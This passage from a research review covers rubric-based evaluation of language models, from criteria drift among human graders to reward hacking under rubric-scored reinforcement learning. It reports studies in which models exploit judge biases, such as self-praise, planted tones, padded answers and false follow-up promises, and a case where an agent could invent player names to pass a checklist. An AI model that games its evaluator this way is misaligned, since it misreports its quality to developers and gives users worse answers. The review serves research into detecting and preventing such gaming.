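For the main study, Shankar and colleagues recruited nine people who had built products with language models. The task was to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, excluding hashtags. Eight participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted.

While grading, five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every entity to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out what their criteria are.

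The rule against hashtags shows why reading the list isn't enough. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another only wanted the # sign gone. EvalGen gave both the same test, which looked for the # character and matched only the second person's grades. Both could have approved the words "no hashtags" without noticing the ambiguity. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

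Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria until they have judged some outputs. If so, a rubric written before anyone has read a conversation will be incomplete, whether a model, a developer or an expert wrote it. The kettle shop's manager might approve "applies the 30-day rule" and only later, on reading the kettle conversation, think of customers who complained in time. A finished rubric could also need revision if a new model or system prompt produces new kinds of replies.

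The study supports the weaker claim that nine people, working on one task for up to 40 minutes, hadn't settled their criteria in advance. This doesn't prove that nobody could. The restaurant, for example, knew its limit of eight guests before its agent took any bookings. It is also unclear whether the participants who relaxed "every" to "most" had understood the task better or had lowered their standards to suit the model. A manager who reads fifty conversations with empty promises of a follow-up might likewise stop minding them.

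### Whether criteria settle

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the matter. They compare their participants to judges in court, who keep refining their standards as new cases arrive, but they didn't test this.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, but the weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and six other criteria stayed stable. People can therefore grade the same thing differently without changing their priorities, and some of the drift in the EvalGen study may have been inconsistency of this kind. However, the list of criteria was fixed, so the experiment couldn't show whether the researchers would have added criteria of their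 own.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) did leave the list of criteria open. Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services each wrote criteria for three requests, first from the request alone and again after reading three answers. Five language models did the same, so their first rubrics were request-derived.

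The people discovered new criteria by reading the answers. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The models' new criteria mostly described what the answers already contained and didn't address errors or omissions.

Reading answers also led experts, lay users and models to add criteria that rewarded features of those answers, such as bullet points or a verdict at the start. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is partly overfitting, where the criteria fit the answers at hand instead of the task.

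Criteria written in advance may be incomplete, but they can include things that reading the outputs wouldn't suggest. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria that required the model to ask the user something, for example about their dietary history. Afterwards they wrote or revised only 0.6, no doubt partly because they had already covered the point. The models wrote no such criteria at either stage. They were models from 2024 with a deliberately minimal prompt, so newer ones may do better, but the restaurant rubric in Foundry's documentation had the same gap, giving no credit for asking about allergies.

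### Clinicians' rubrics and unreviewed ones

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics written by clinicians with rubrics from OpenAI's o3 model that no clinician had reviewed. Chen and colleagues list this study among methods that keep people involved, and report that it reached "clinician-level agreement at a fraction of the cost", so a reader might wrongly think the savings came from having clinicians correct a model's drafts.

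The rubrics are for scoring notes produced by Hyperscribe, a tool that turns recorded medical visits into chart entries. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians each wrote a rubric and o3 wrote a third. Each rubric was specific to one visit, so they resemble request-derived rubrics more than purpose-derived ones.

The clinicians first read three to five notes for the case and picked the best and the worst. Shah and colleagues then had an LLM judge score both notes three times with the clinician's rubric. They accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics created in the project passed. Some of the others may have been early attempts, but even experts who have just read the outputs often seem to need several tries to put their preference into words.

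o3 saw the transcript and the patient's chart but none of the notes to be compared, and its rubrics didn't have to pass this test. Each rubric then ranked ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. The table gives the median Kendall's tau between rankings.

| Version of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
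| 3 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The o3 rubrics lagged on the first four versions and caught up on the last three. By then most notes scored near the maximum, which left little to rank and lowered agreement between clinicians. Shah and colleagues also think the o3 rubrics improved, because their agreement with the clinicians' rubrics rose slightly. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, and the same rubrics were apparently used for all seven versions, so the rise must have come from changes in the notes.

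Criteria drift might explain part of the pattern, though the study doesn't test this. If the clinicians wrote their criteria in response to faults in the notes they had read, those criteria would be less useful for telling notes apart once later versions corrected the faults.

The agreement is also weak evidence about the rubrics' content. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating the chart, and the median clinician's rubric had only five criteria in total. Shah and colleagues note that two rubrics can rank notes identically while emphasising different things. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the work.

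A clinician's rubric took about 18 minutes and cost $29.50, while one from o3 cost $0.02. The o3 rubric is over a thousand times cheaper because it leaves the clinician out, so the saving can't count as evidence for human review.

*ClinAlign* (2026) gives a better idea of what review costs. One physician revised each draft set of criteria, a second audited the changes, and the set was final only when both agreed. The work on 7,034 sets took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per set. Developers can afford that, but it is unclear whether a physician who spends less than three minutes on a draft will notice a missing criterion.

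### Votes on items and ratings of replies

*MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used experts mainly as a filter. Its benchmark has 5,200 invented patients and more than 60,000 criteria, most of them questions a doctor should ask during the consultation. Language models wrote the criteria from each patient's case and from medical guidelines, and other models scored, checked and revised them.

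Three experts then voted to keep or delete each criterion, with two votes needed to keep it, and could suggest changes. This procedure can remove an irrelevant question, but it has no explicit step for adding one that the models omitted. If a list lacks a question about pregnancy, an AI doctor gets no credit for asking it.

Gong and colleagues don't report how many criteria the experts deleted or whether the rubrics were better afterwards. They report that a panel of LLM judges matched experts' verdicts with an F1 of 75% to 79%, but that score measures how well the judges apply the criteria.

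*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave experts almost the opposite role in building a system to judge how human a chatbot sounds. Three experts rated replies as fatally flawed, poor or good, but wrote no criteria. The system learned from 50 conversations with four replies each, chosen because all three experts had agreed on every reply. Language models proposed criteria that might explain the ratings, scored the replies, looked for the causes of disagreements with the experts' ratings, and revised the criteria.

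Over ten rounds, the system's agreement with the experts on the quality of replies without fatal flaws rose from 65.4% to 86.6%. A rise was expected, because the system was learning from these replies. On 178 other conversations, it correctly identified the better of two replies, or a tie, 78% of the time, compared with 58% for the next best methods. But when the experts had rated one reply higher, its lead over Inverse CAI was only 87% to 85%, so most of its advantage came from recognising ties.

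The test also somewhat favoured GrowLoop. It counted only the replies on which all three experts agreed, about half of the total. GrowLoop had also used its own rubric to help generate the test conversations, and conversations written to probe the rubric's criteria are unlikely to reveal what the rubric lacks.

Ratings can still add a rule that none of the experts wrote down. In one example, a user who is cooking against the clock asks a voice assistant for help, and the experts prefer a one-sentence reply. All nine rival methods chose the longer reply, but GrowLoop had learned to judge length by what the user asked for. Experts can also miss problems when they read conversations. In another conversation, all three gave acceptable ratings to a reply that offered a diagnosis and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor, while the LLM judge flagged the problem.

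### Anchoring on a draft

A reviewer who starts from a plausible draft may correct its items without noticing what is missing. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting point "anchoring".

The EvalGen study contains hints of it. One participant found the suggested list too long, deleted some criteria and decided that the rest covered everything. That person later rated how well the resulting tests matched their grades at 1 out of 7, the lowest rating among the nine participants, although the problem may have been the tests rather than the criteria. Another participant, who had graded outputs before seeing any suggestions, found rules "that aren't included in the prompt".

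However, participants usually deleted some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own, so the draft didn't stop them from thinking. One said the draft cured their writer's block.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating language models' answers sometimes missed errors because they rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness. Generated rubrics often have the same qualities, so people may miss their flaws too, though the experiment didn't test rubrics. Careful human scoring doesn't make up for a poor rubric either, since people in RubricBench chose the better answer only 61% of the time when they used generated rubrics.

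*iRULER* (2026) offers some reassurance. People who got feedback from a model on each criterion, with explanations, wrote rubrics that scored 86.3 on average, compared with 79.7 for people who got scores without explanations and 78.4 for people who got ordinary written comments. But a language model graded the rubrics, and the study compared kinds of feedback, so it doesn't show what happens when a reviewer starts with a finished draft.

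Chen and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Shi and others in which experts refined a model's draft rubrics once. People who then used the same rubrics agreed with one another more, but this doesn't show that the rubrics were complete.

It is reasonable to worry that reviewers anchor on a generated rubric, but there is little direct evidence so far that they do. An experiment could test this by removing an important criterion from a good draft, giving the draft to half of the reviewers and a blank page to the others, and counting how many in each group include the criterion. Shah and colleagues had a similar setup, in which clinicians could start from either an empty rubric or a pre-filled one, but they don't compare the results.

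### What to show a reviewer

Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before they see any outputs, and again afterwards if the budget allows. Holding back the generated draft at first also seems sensible, because it might anchor the experts. They can use it later to look for criteria they forgot.

The reviewer then needs conversations to read. One EvalGen participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first. That number is a guess, and it works better for finding common failures than rare ones. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 20, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including it. If it occurs in one in 100, the chance is 18%, and the reviewer would have to read about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it.

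A tool can reduce how much a reviewer has to read by picking out conversations that look bad. EvalGen estimates which outputs are likely to be poor, partly from the tests it has already drafted, and uses those estimates to choose what to show next. But a fault that no test covers won't make an output look suspicious, so the reviewer should also see some random conversations. For the kettle shop, it would also make sense to include refusals, complaints and other situations where the right conduct is hard to specify.

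Comparing outputs helps people turn a vague preference into a criterion. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) argues that people have to compare outputs that deserve different scores, and also outputs that deserve the same score, to see what they share. Shah and colleagues' best and worst notes allow the comparison between different scores. They also serve as a check on the rubric, which needs more work if it can't separate them.

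Reviewers should also see the verdict on each criterion. Three EvalGen participants found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving one overall grade. All nine liked a table that showed how each test had judged each output, and most used it to look for good outputs that a test had failed. Reviewers judging an agent also need the full trace to catch faults like the kettle shop's false promise.

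If the reviewer rewrites a criterion, the developer should be wary of letting a model polish the wording, because Sharma and colleagues found that such polishing reduced agreement between judges and people. The review may also need to be repeated. One EvalGen participant asked whether they would have to redo the entire process as time went on. Shankar and colleagues suggest that tools collect people's grades on new outputs from real use and adapt the tests accordingly. Microsoft's task-level rubrics similarly draw their criteria from comments on real conversations.

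## InfiMed-ORBIT and CHERRL: what agents learn when rubric scores are the reward

When a rubric is used only for evaluation, a gap in it makes the scores less informative but doesn't change the agent. Once a developer uses the scores to improve the agent, the agent does more of whatever raises them, including behaviour the rubric should have penalised. Raising a score without doing better at what it should measure is called reward hacking.

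Selecting the highest-scoring responses can make a fault more common, even without training. Suppose 5% of the kettle chatbot's drafts falsely promise a follow-up, and a judge always scores these drafts highest because they sound as if somebody is dealing with the problem. If the chatbot writes ten drafts for each customer and sends the highest-scoring one, about 40% of customers get a false promise. Training can raise that share further, because each round starts from the model the last round produced.

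### Training on rubric scores

Reinforcement learning from a rubric repeats a short cycle, usually hundreds of times:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, often eight.
2. A judge applies the rubric to each answer, and a formula turns the verdicts into one number, the reward.
3. The training algorithm compares the rewards and adjusts the model, so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

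The training experiments described below all use some version of an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In its standard form, the size of the push for or against an answer depends on its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the kettle chatbot writes eight replies. Six honest ones get 0.7, and two that falsely promise a follow-up get 0.9. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the advantage is −0.58 for each honest reply and +1.73 for each false promise. If the false promises had scored only 0.71, the advantages would be the same, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. A scoring flaw too small to matter when the shop reads the scores can therefore affect what the chatbot learns, at least when little else separates the replies.

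### InfiMed-ORBIT: a small model learns from medical rubrics

Training on generated rubrics can also work well. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut off 2,082 medical consultations where the doctor was due to reply and had the model in training write the reply. Each rubric covers one conversation, so it is request-derived, but the model that wrote it was also given rubrics for other cases.

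For each conversation, a search finds similar cases among about 4,000 from HealthBench, along with individual criteria on related topics. The system passes the three closest cases, with their physician-written rubrics, and 15 further criteria to the model DeepSeek-R1, which writes new criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. The prompt prohibits copying. It also requires every criterion with negative points to describe a visible mistake and warns against phrases such as "does not", which should prevent the reversed signs that Dhole and Agichtein's model produced.

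Wang, Liu and colleagues then tried to remove material from which the model had little left to learn. The untrained model wrote eight replies to each conversation, and a judge scored them. One filter dropped conversations whose replies already scored well, and another dropped criteria that most replies already met. With a cut-off of 75%, the first filter left 1,403 conversations, and the second left 14,411 of about 25,000 criteria.

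The filters saved computing time and kept replies shorter, but they didn't raise the score. The model scored 20.2 on the hardest part of HealthBench when trained without a filter, and 19.7 and 19.9 when trained with these two filters for fewer steps. With the strictest filter on conversations, it scored only 14.5.

Dropping criteria that the model already meets carries the same risk as giving the kettle shop's refund rule almost no weight. The model may stop meeting those criteria during training because the reward no longer penalizes it for failing them.

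The main test was HealthBench-Hard, the 1,000 most difficult cases in HealthBench. The trained model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and GPT-4.1 was the judge.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained on about 2,000 conversations | Trained on about 28,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 48.9 |
| Context awareness | 0 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 |
| Instruction following | 45.0 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
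| Communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 | 42.1 |
| Total score | 7.0 | 27.5 | 37.3 |

With the largest training set, the model outscored Baichuan-M2, a medical model eight times its size that scored 34.5. Some of the improvement matters a great deal to patients. In one case, a woman reports severe mood swings a month after giving birth. The untrained model reassures her, while the trained one also tells her to contact emergency services if she has thoughts of harming herself or others.

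However, communication got worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues think the criteria that penalise mistakes led the model to write longer, more defensive replies. In the unfiltered run, the average reply grew from about 560 tokens (words or parts of words) early in training to 2,288 at the end.

It is also unclear how much the rubrics added to what the model could have learned by imitation. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained the same small model to copy Baichuan-M2's replies, it scored 4.7 points below the rubric-trained model on 200 cases (95% confidence interval for the difference, −1.2 to 10.5).

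### A shared source for the training rubrics and the test

The example rubrics and the test both come from HealthBench. Wang, Liu and colleagues excluded the 1,000 test cases from the search and found that very few cases in the pool closely matched a test case in both conversation and rubric. The rubrics alone were often much more alike, which the team attributes to shared templates. They describe the result as generalisation to "unseen prompts within a common rubric framework". They also prompt DeepSeek-R1 for criteria on the same five qualities that HealthBench reports.

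In a separate comparison that used a different judge, the untrained model scored 7.2. Training on rubrics that DeepSeek-R1 wrote without retrieved examples raised the score to 10.7, and training on rubrics it wrote with them raised it to 17.9, so about two thirds of the improvement depended on retrieval. The examples made the criteria more specific to each case, but they also showed DeepSeek-R1 what HealthBench's physicians tend to reward. The gain from retrieval could therefore reflect better medical advice, better knowledge of the test, or both.

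The shared source probably isn't the whole explanation. In a shorter run, rubrics based on examples from four language models did about as well as those based on physicians' examples (15.6 versus 15.3). The rubrics based on the models' examples cost about $4,000 per thousand, compared with $50 when reusing HealthBench's examples. A physician also rated 90.7% of the generated criteria in 60 cases as clinically meaningful, which suggests that the criteria are relevant but doesn't show that they are complete.

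The choice of rubric generator also made a large difference. The model scored about 20 points after training on DeepSeek-R1's rubrics, but only 11 or 12 after training on GPT-5-Chat's. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat tended not to list dangerous mistakes, such as recommending certain painkillers to a patient with a suspected stomach bleed. As with ASSERT's filtered models, avoiding harmful content meant that the rubric lacked criteria where they were most needed.

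So training on generated rubrics can teach a model to do what HealthBench's physicians wanted in cases it hasn't seen. Other physicians would have to compare the replies, ideally without a rubric, to find out whether patients get better advice.

### CHERRL: planting a flaw in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of every answer, so nobody can say exactly when a model starts to exploit its judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaws themselves, in an environment called CHERRL. One judge scores the answer against a rubric, and another looks only for a planted feature:

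reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Qwen3-4B, the model being trained, gets only the total, while the experimenters see both parts. The rubrics came with the two sets of tasks, so CHERRL tests what happens when a judge is biased, regardless of who wrote the rubrics.

The planted features were particular words, a tone that includes blessings, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. Wang, Hao and colleagues tried each on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

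They dated the start of reward hacking with two signals: the average gap between the total reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the planted feature. Hacking begins at the first training step where both signals, after smoothing, pass their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and used the step that came up most often.

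The odds ratio in the table compares how often successful and unsuccessful answers contained the feature during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means the feature was less common in successful answers.

| Planted preference | Task | Hacking begins at step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Medical | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
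| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Layout | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

Training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4 on the medical benchmark and from 31.7 to 33.3 on the instruction benchmark. Every hacked model did worse than it could have without the bias.

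The model usually found a bias sooner if the favored feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise tended to come with poor answers, so lower rubric scores probably offset some of its bonus at first. Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. A developer who stopped checking after a few hundred steps would have missed it.

Two of the eight combinations, tone on instruction tasks and layout on medical questions, never led to hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced those features in those settings and so never learned to exploit the bonus. Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly, except with the layout bias. The small model produced that layout in only 66% of attempts even when prompted to, so a more capable model might have exploited the bias faster.

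A general benchmark may not reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares pairs of answers, the model that learned to praise itself on instruction tasks scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the cleanly trained model.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs without seeing the planted bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut might be, and measures when that shortcut became common. Its best version's estimate was within 16 training steps of the reference point in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the layout run. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in half of the runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

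### Gaps that a better judge doesn't close

CHERRL uses its rubric score to measure true quality, so if a model exploits something the rubric leaves out, both the reward and that measure can still be high. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished harm caused by a judge's mistakes from harm that remains when the judge applies the rubric well.

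They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a collection that language models wrote for individual questions. These rubrics are request-derived, though the generators also had reference answers. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is weak at this task, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models not used in training checked the judges' verdicts using the same rubrics.

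Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three checkers reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. For example, they gave credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, or inferred a claim the answer never made.

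The model trained with the strong judge still got worse in important ways. On medical questions, the three frontier models preferred its answer to the untrained model's for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer for 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

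Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that check whether the answer avoids faults or makes true claims. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the other group fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims.

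This is the best evidence in these studies that omissions do harm during training, but it has limits. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link with the missing penalties as a correlation and trained only one model per setting, and no people took part in the comparison without a rubric. The three judges may also all favor shorter answers. Still, the same judges reached opposite conclusions with and without the rubric, so their ability to read the answers can't explain the reversal.

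InfiMed-ORBIT's score could have risen despite some of the same deterioration. Its model improved most in completeness and got worse at communication, and HealthBench gives 76% of its weight to criteria that reward including things. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal on HealthBench.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require other judges. They measured how closely the model's ordinary behaviour resembled its behaviour when it could read the rubric. Under the weak judge, this resemblance stopped growing at about the time real progress on the rubric stopped, although the reward kept rising. But the model reads the same rubric, so the method can't be expected to reveal criteria the rubric leaves out.

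None of these experiments trained a model on a purpose-derived rubric. The danger might be greater with one, because the model would be scored against the same short list in every conversation and any omission would recur. With request-derived rubrics, a requirement missing from one list may still appear in another.

### Adding criteria during training

Developers can add new criteria when training reveals new problems. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), the model o3-mini compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. Eight comparisons per request produce about eight new criteria after the system removes duplicates.

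Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric:

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ S × Σ|wᵢ|

Here g_true is the average adjustment that training would make with the complete rubric, and g_rubric is the average adjustment it makes with the actual rubric. The sum is over the weights of the missing criteria, and S depends on how sensitive the model's answers are to adjustments. Adding a missing criterion lowers the maximum error, but the actual error may be much smaller than the maximum, and the bound doesn't help find missing criteria.

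The experiment started from rubrics people had written for individual requests. The results in the last three columns come from an LLM judge that compared the model's answers with another model's. The length-controlled figure corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Source of the reward | Score on human rubrics | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, length-controlled | Arena-Hard wins |
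|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 58.8 | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| Generated rubrics | 58.8 | 39.5% | 28.2% | 51.5% |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Human rubrics plus new criteria | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The rubrics o3-mini generated in advance did about as well as a judge with no rubric. The new criteria improved results on every measure, but their gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 8.6 points to 2.4 after correcting for length. Training on human rubrics alone did not improve the length-corrected score.

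Some of the new criteria express real values, such as including only relevant details supported by evidence. Others block visible tricks, such as listing far more items than anyone needs. But under the prompt, o3-mini must base every criterion on one of the two answers and may not add any from its own knowledge. If neither version of the kettle chatbot looks for the customer's first message, comparing them won't produce a criterion that requires it.

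The same limit applies to honesty about missing evidence. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests generated rubrics on questions that the available evidence can't answer. In one example, an answer that falsely gave a definite probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than the honest one. If the current and earlier models both invent a figure, comparing their answers may only produce a criterion about how well they present it.

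Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, give the rubric generator more information. DR Tulu is an agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a model searches for documents on each question and writes criteria from them, so the rubrics are request-derived but also draw on outside sources. During training, the model reads the agent's latest answers and search results and adds criteria for new strengths and weaknesses. For instance, if the agent copies passages word for word to improve its citation score, a new criterion can penalise the copying.

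Outside documents can provide information that no answer contains. For the kettle shop, a search might find the law on faulty goods, which could give the customer rights that the shop's instructions don't mention.

In an early test of fixed rubrics, 500 steps of training on rubrics written from the question alone raised the average score on four benchmarks from 54.7 to 55.6. Rubrics based on a search raised it to 56.7. The small average gain from the question-only rubrics is misleading, because they raised the score on one benchmark by almost ten points and lowered it on the other three.

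Removing the criteria added during training lowered scores by up to two points on average. That figure covers all the added criteria together, so it doesn't show how well the penalty for copying worked. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward in training didn't always mean better benchmark results.

DR Tulu keeps the added criteria that best separate the current answers and discards any on which all the answers score the same. This works well for detecting new tricks, but it also discards rules that every answer follows, much as InfiMed-ORBIT's filter does. If the agent later starts to break such a rule, the generator has to detect this and write the rule again. The criteria from the initial search are kept throughout, so developers could protect essential rules by including them in that set.

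Both methods mostly fix faults that appear in the model's answers, and DR Tulu's searches can also add missing facts. Neither method includes input from the people affected on what matters to them.

Other remedies keep the same list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits some criteria at random at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes how the verdicts combine into a reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training, on the grounds that methods applied during training leave the faults in place.

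### Retrying until the rubric passes

An agent can come under the same pressure without training. Mastra, a toolkit for building agents, added a rubric scorer in July 2026 that checks an agent's work during the run. As Scanlon (2026) explains in *Introducing Rubric Scorers for Mastra Agents*, a judge applies a list of pass/fail criteria, and the agent receives the failed ones and tries again. The developer writes the criteria, but the method could also use a generated list.

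In Mastra's example, an agent writes a report on a football match. The report must give the score in a set format, name exactly 11 players for each team, contain two short paragraphs about the match, and link to at least two outside sources. The developer can require the report to meet all four criteria and can limit the number of steps, here to six.

These checks are useful if the agent forgot a section. But no criterion requires the players' names to be correct or the sources to support the report. If the agent can't find one team's line-up and says so, the report fails. The agent then learns that it needs 11 names, and it could satisfy the criterion by inventing the missing ones.

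Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passes a bad report 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, a bad report has a 41% chance of passing within five attempts. The errors may not be independent, and the chance would then be lower if a judge that rejects a fault once tends to reject it again, as it may well do. The chance could also be higher, because the agent sees why each attempt failed and can revise the next one to address those reasons.

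The model itself doesn't change, so a trick it finds in one run won't automatically carry over to the next. The developer can also reduce the risk by keeping some checks out of the feedback loop. For the football report, a separate check could compare the names with an official team sheet and send any mismatch to a person, without telling the agent what to write.
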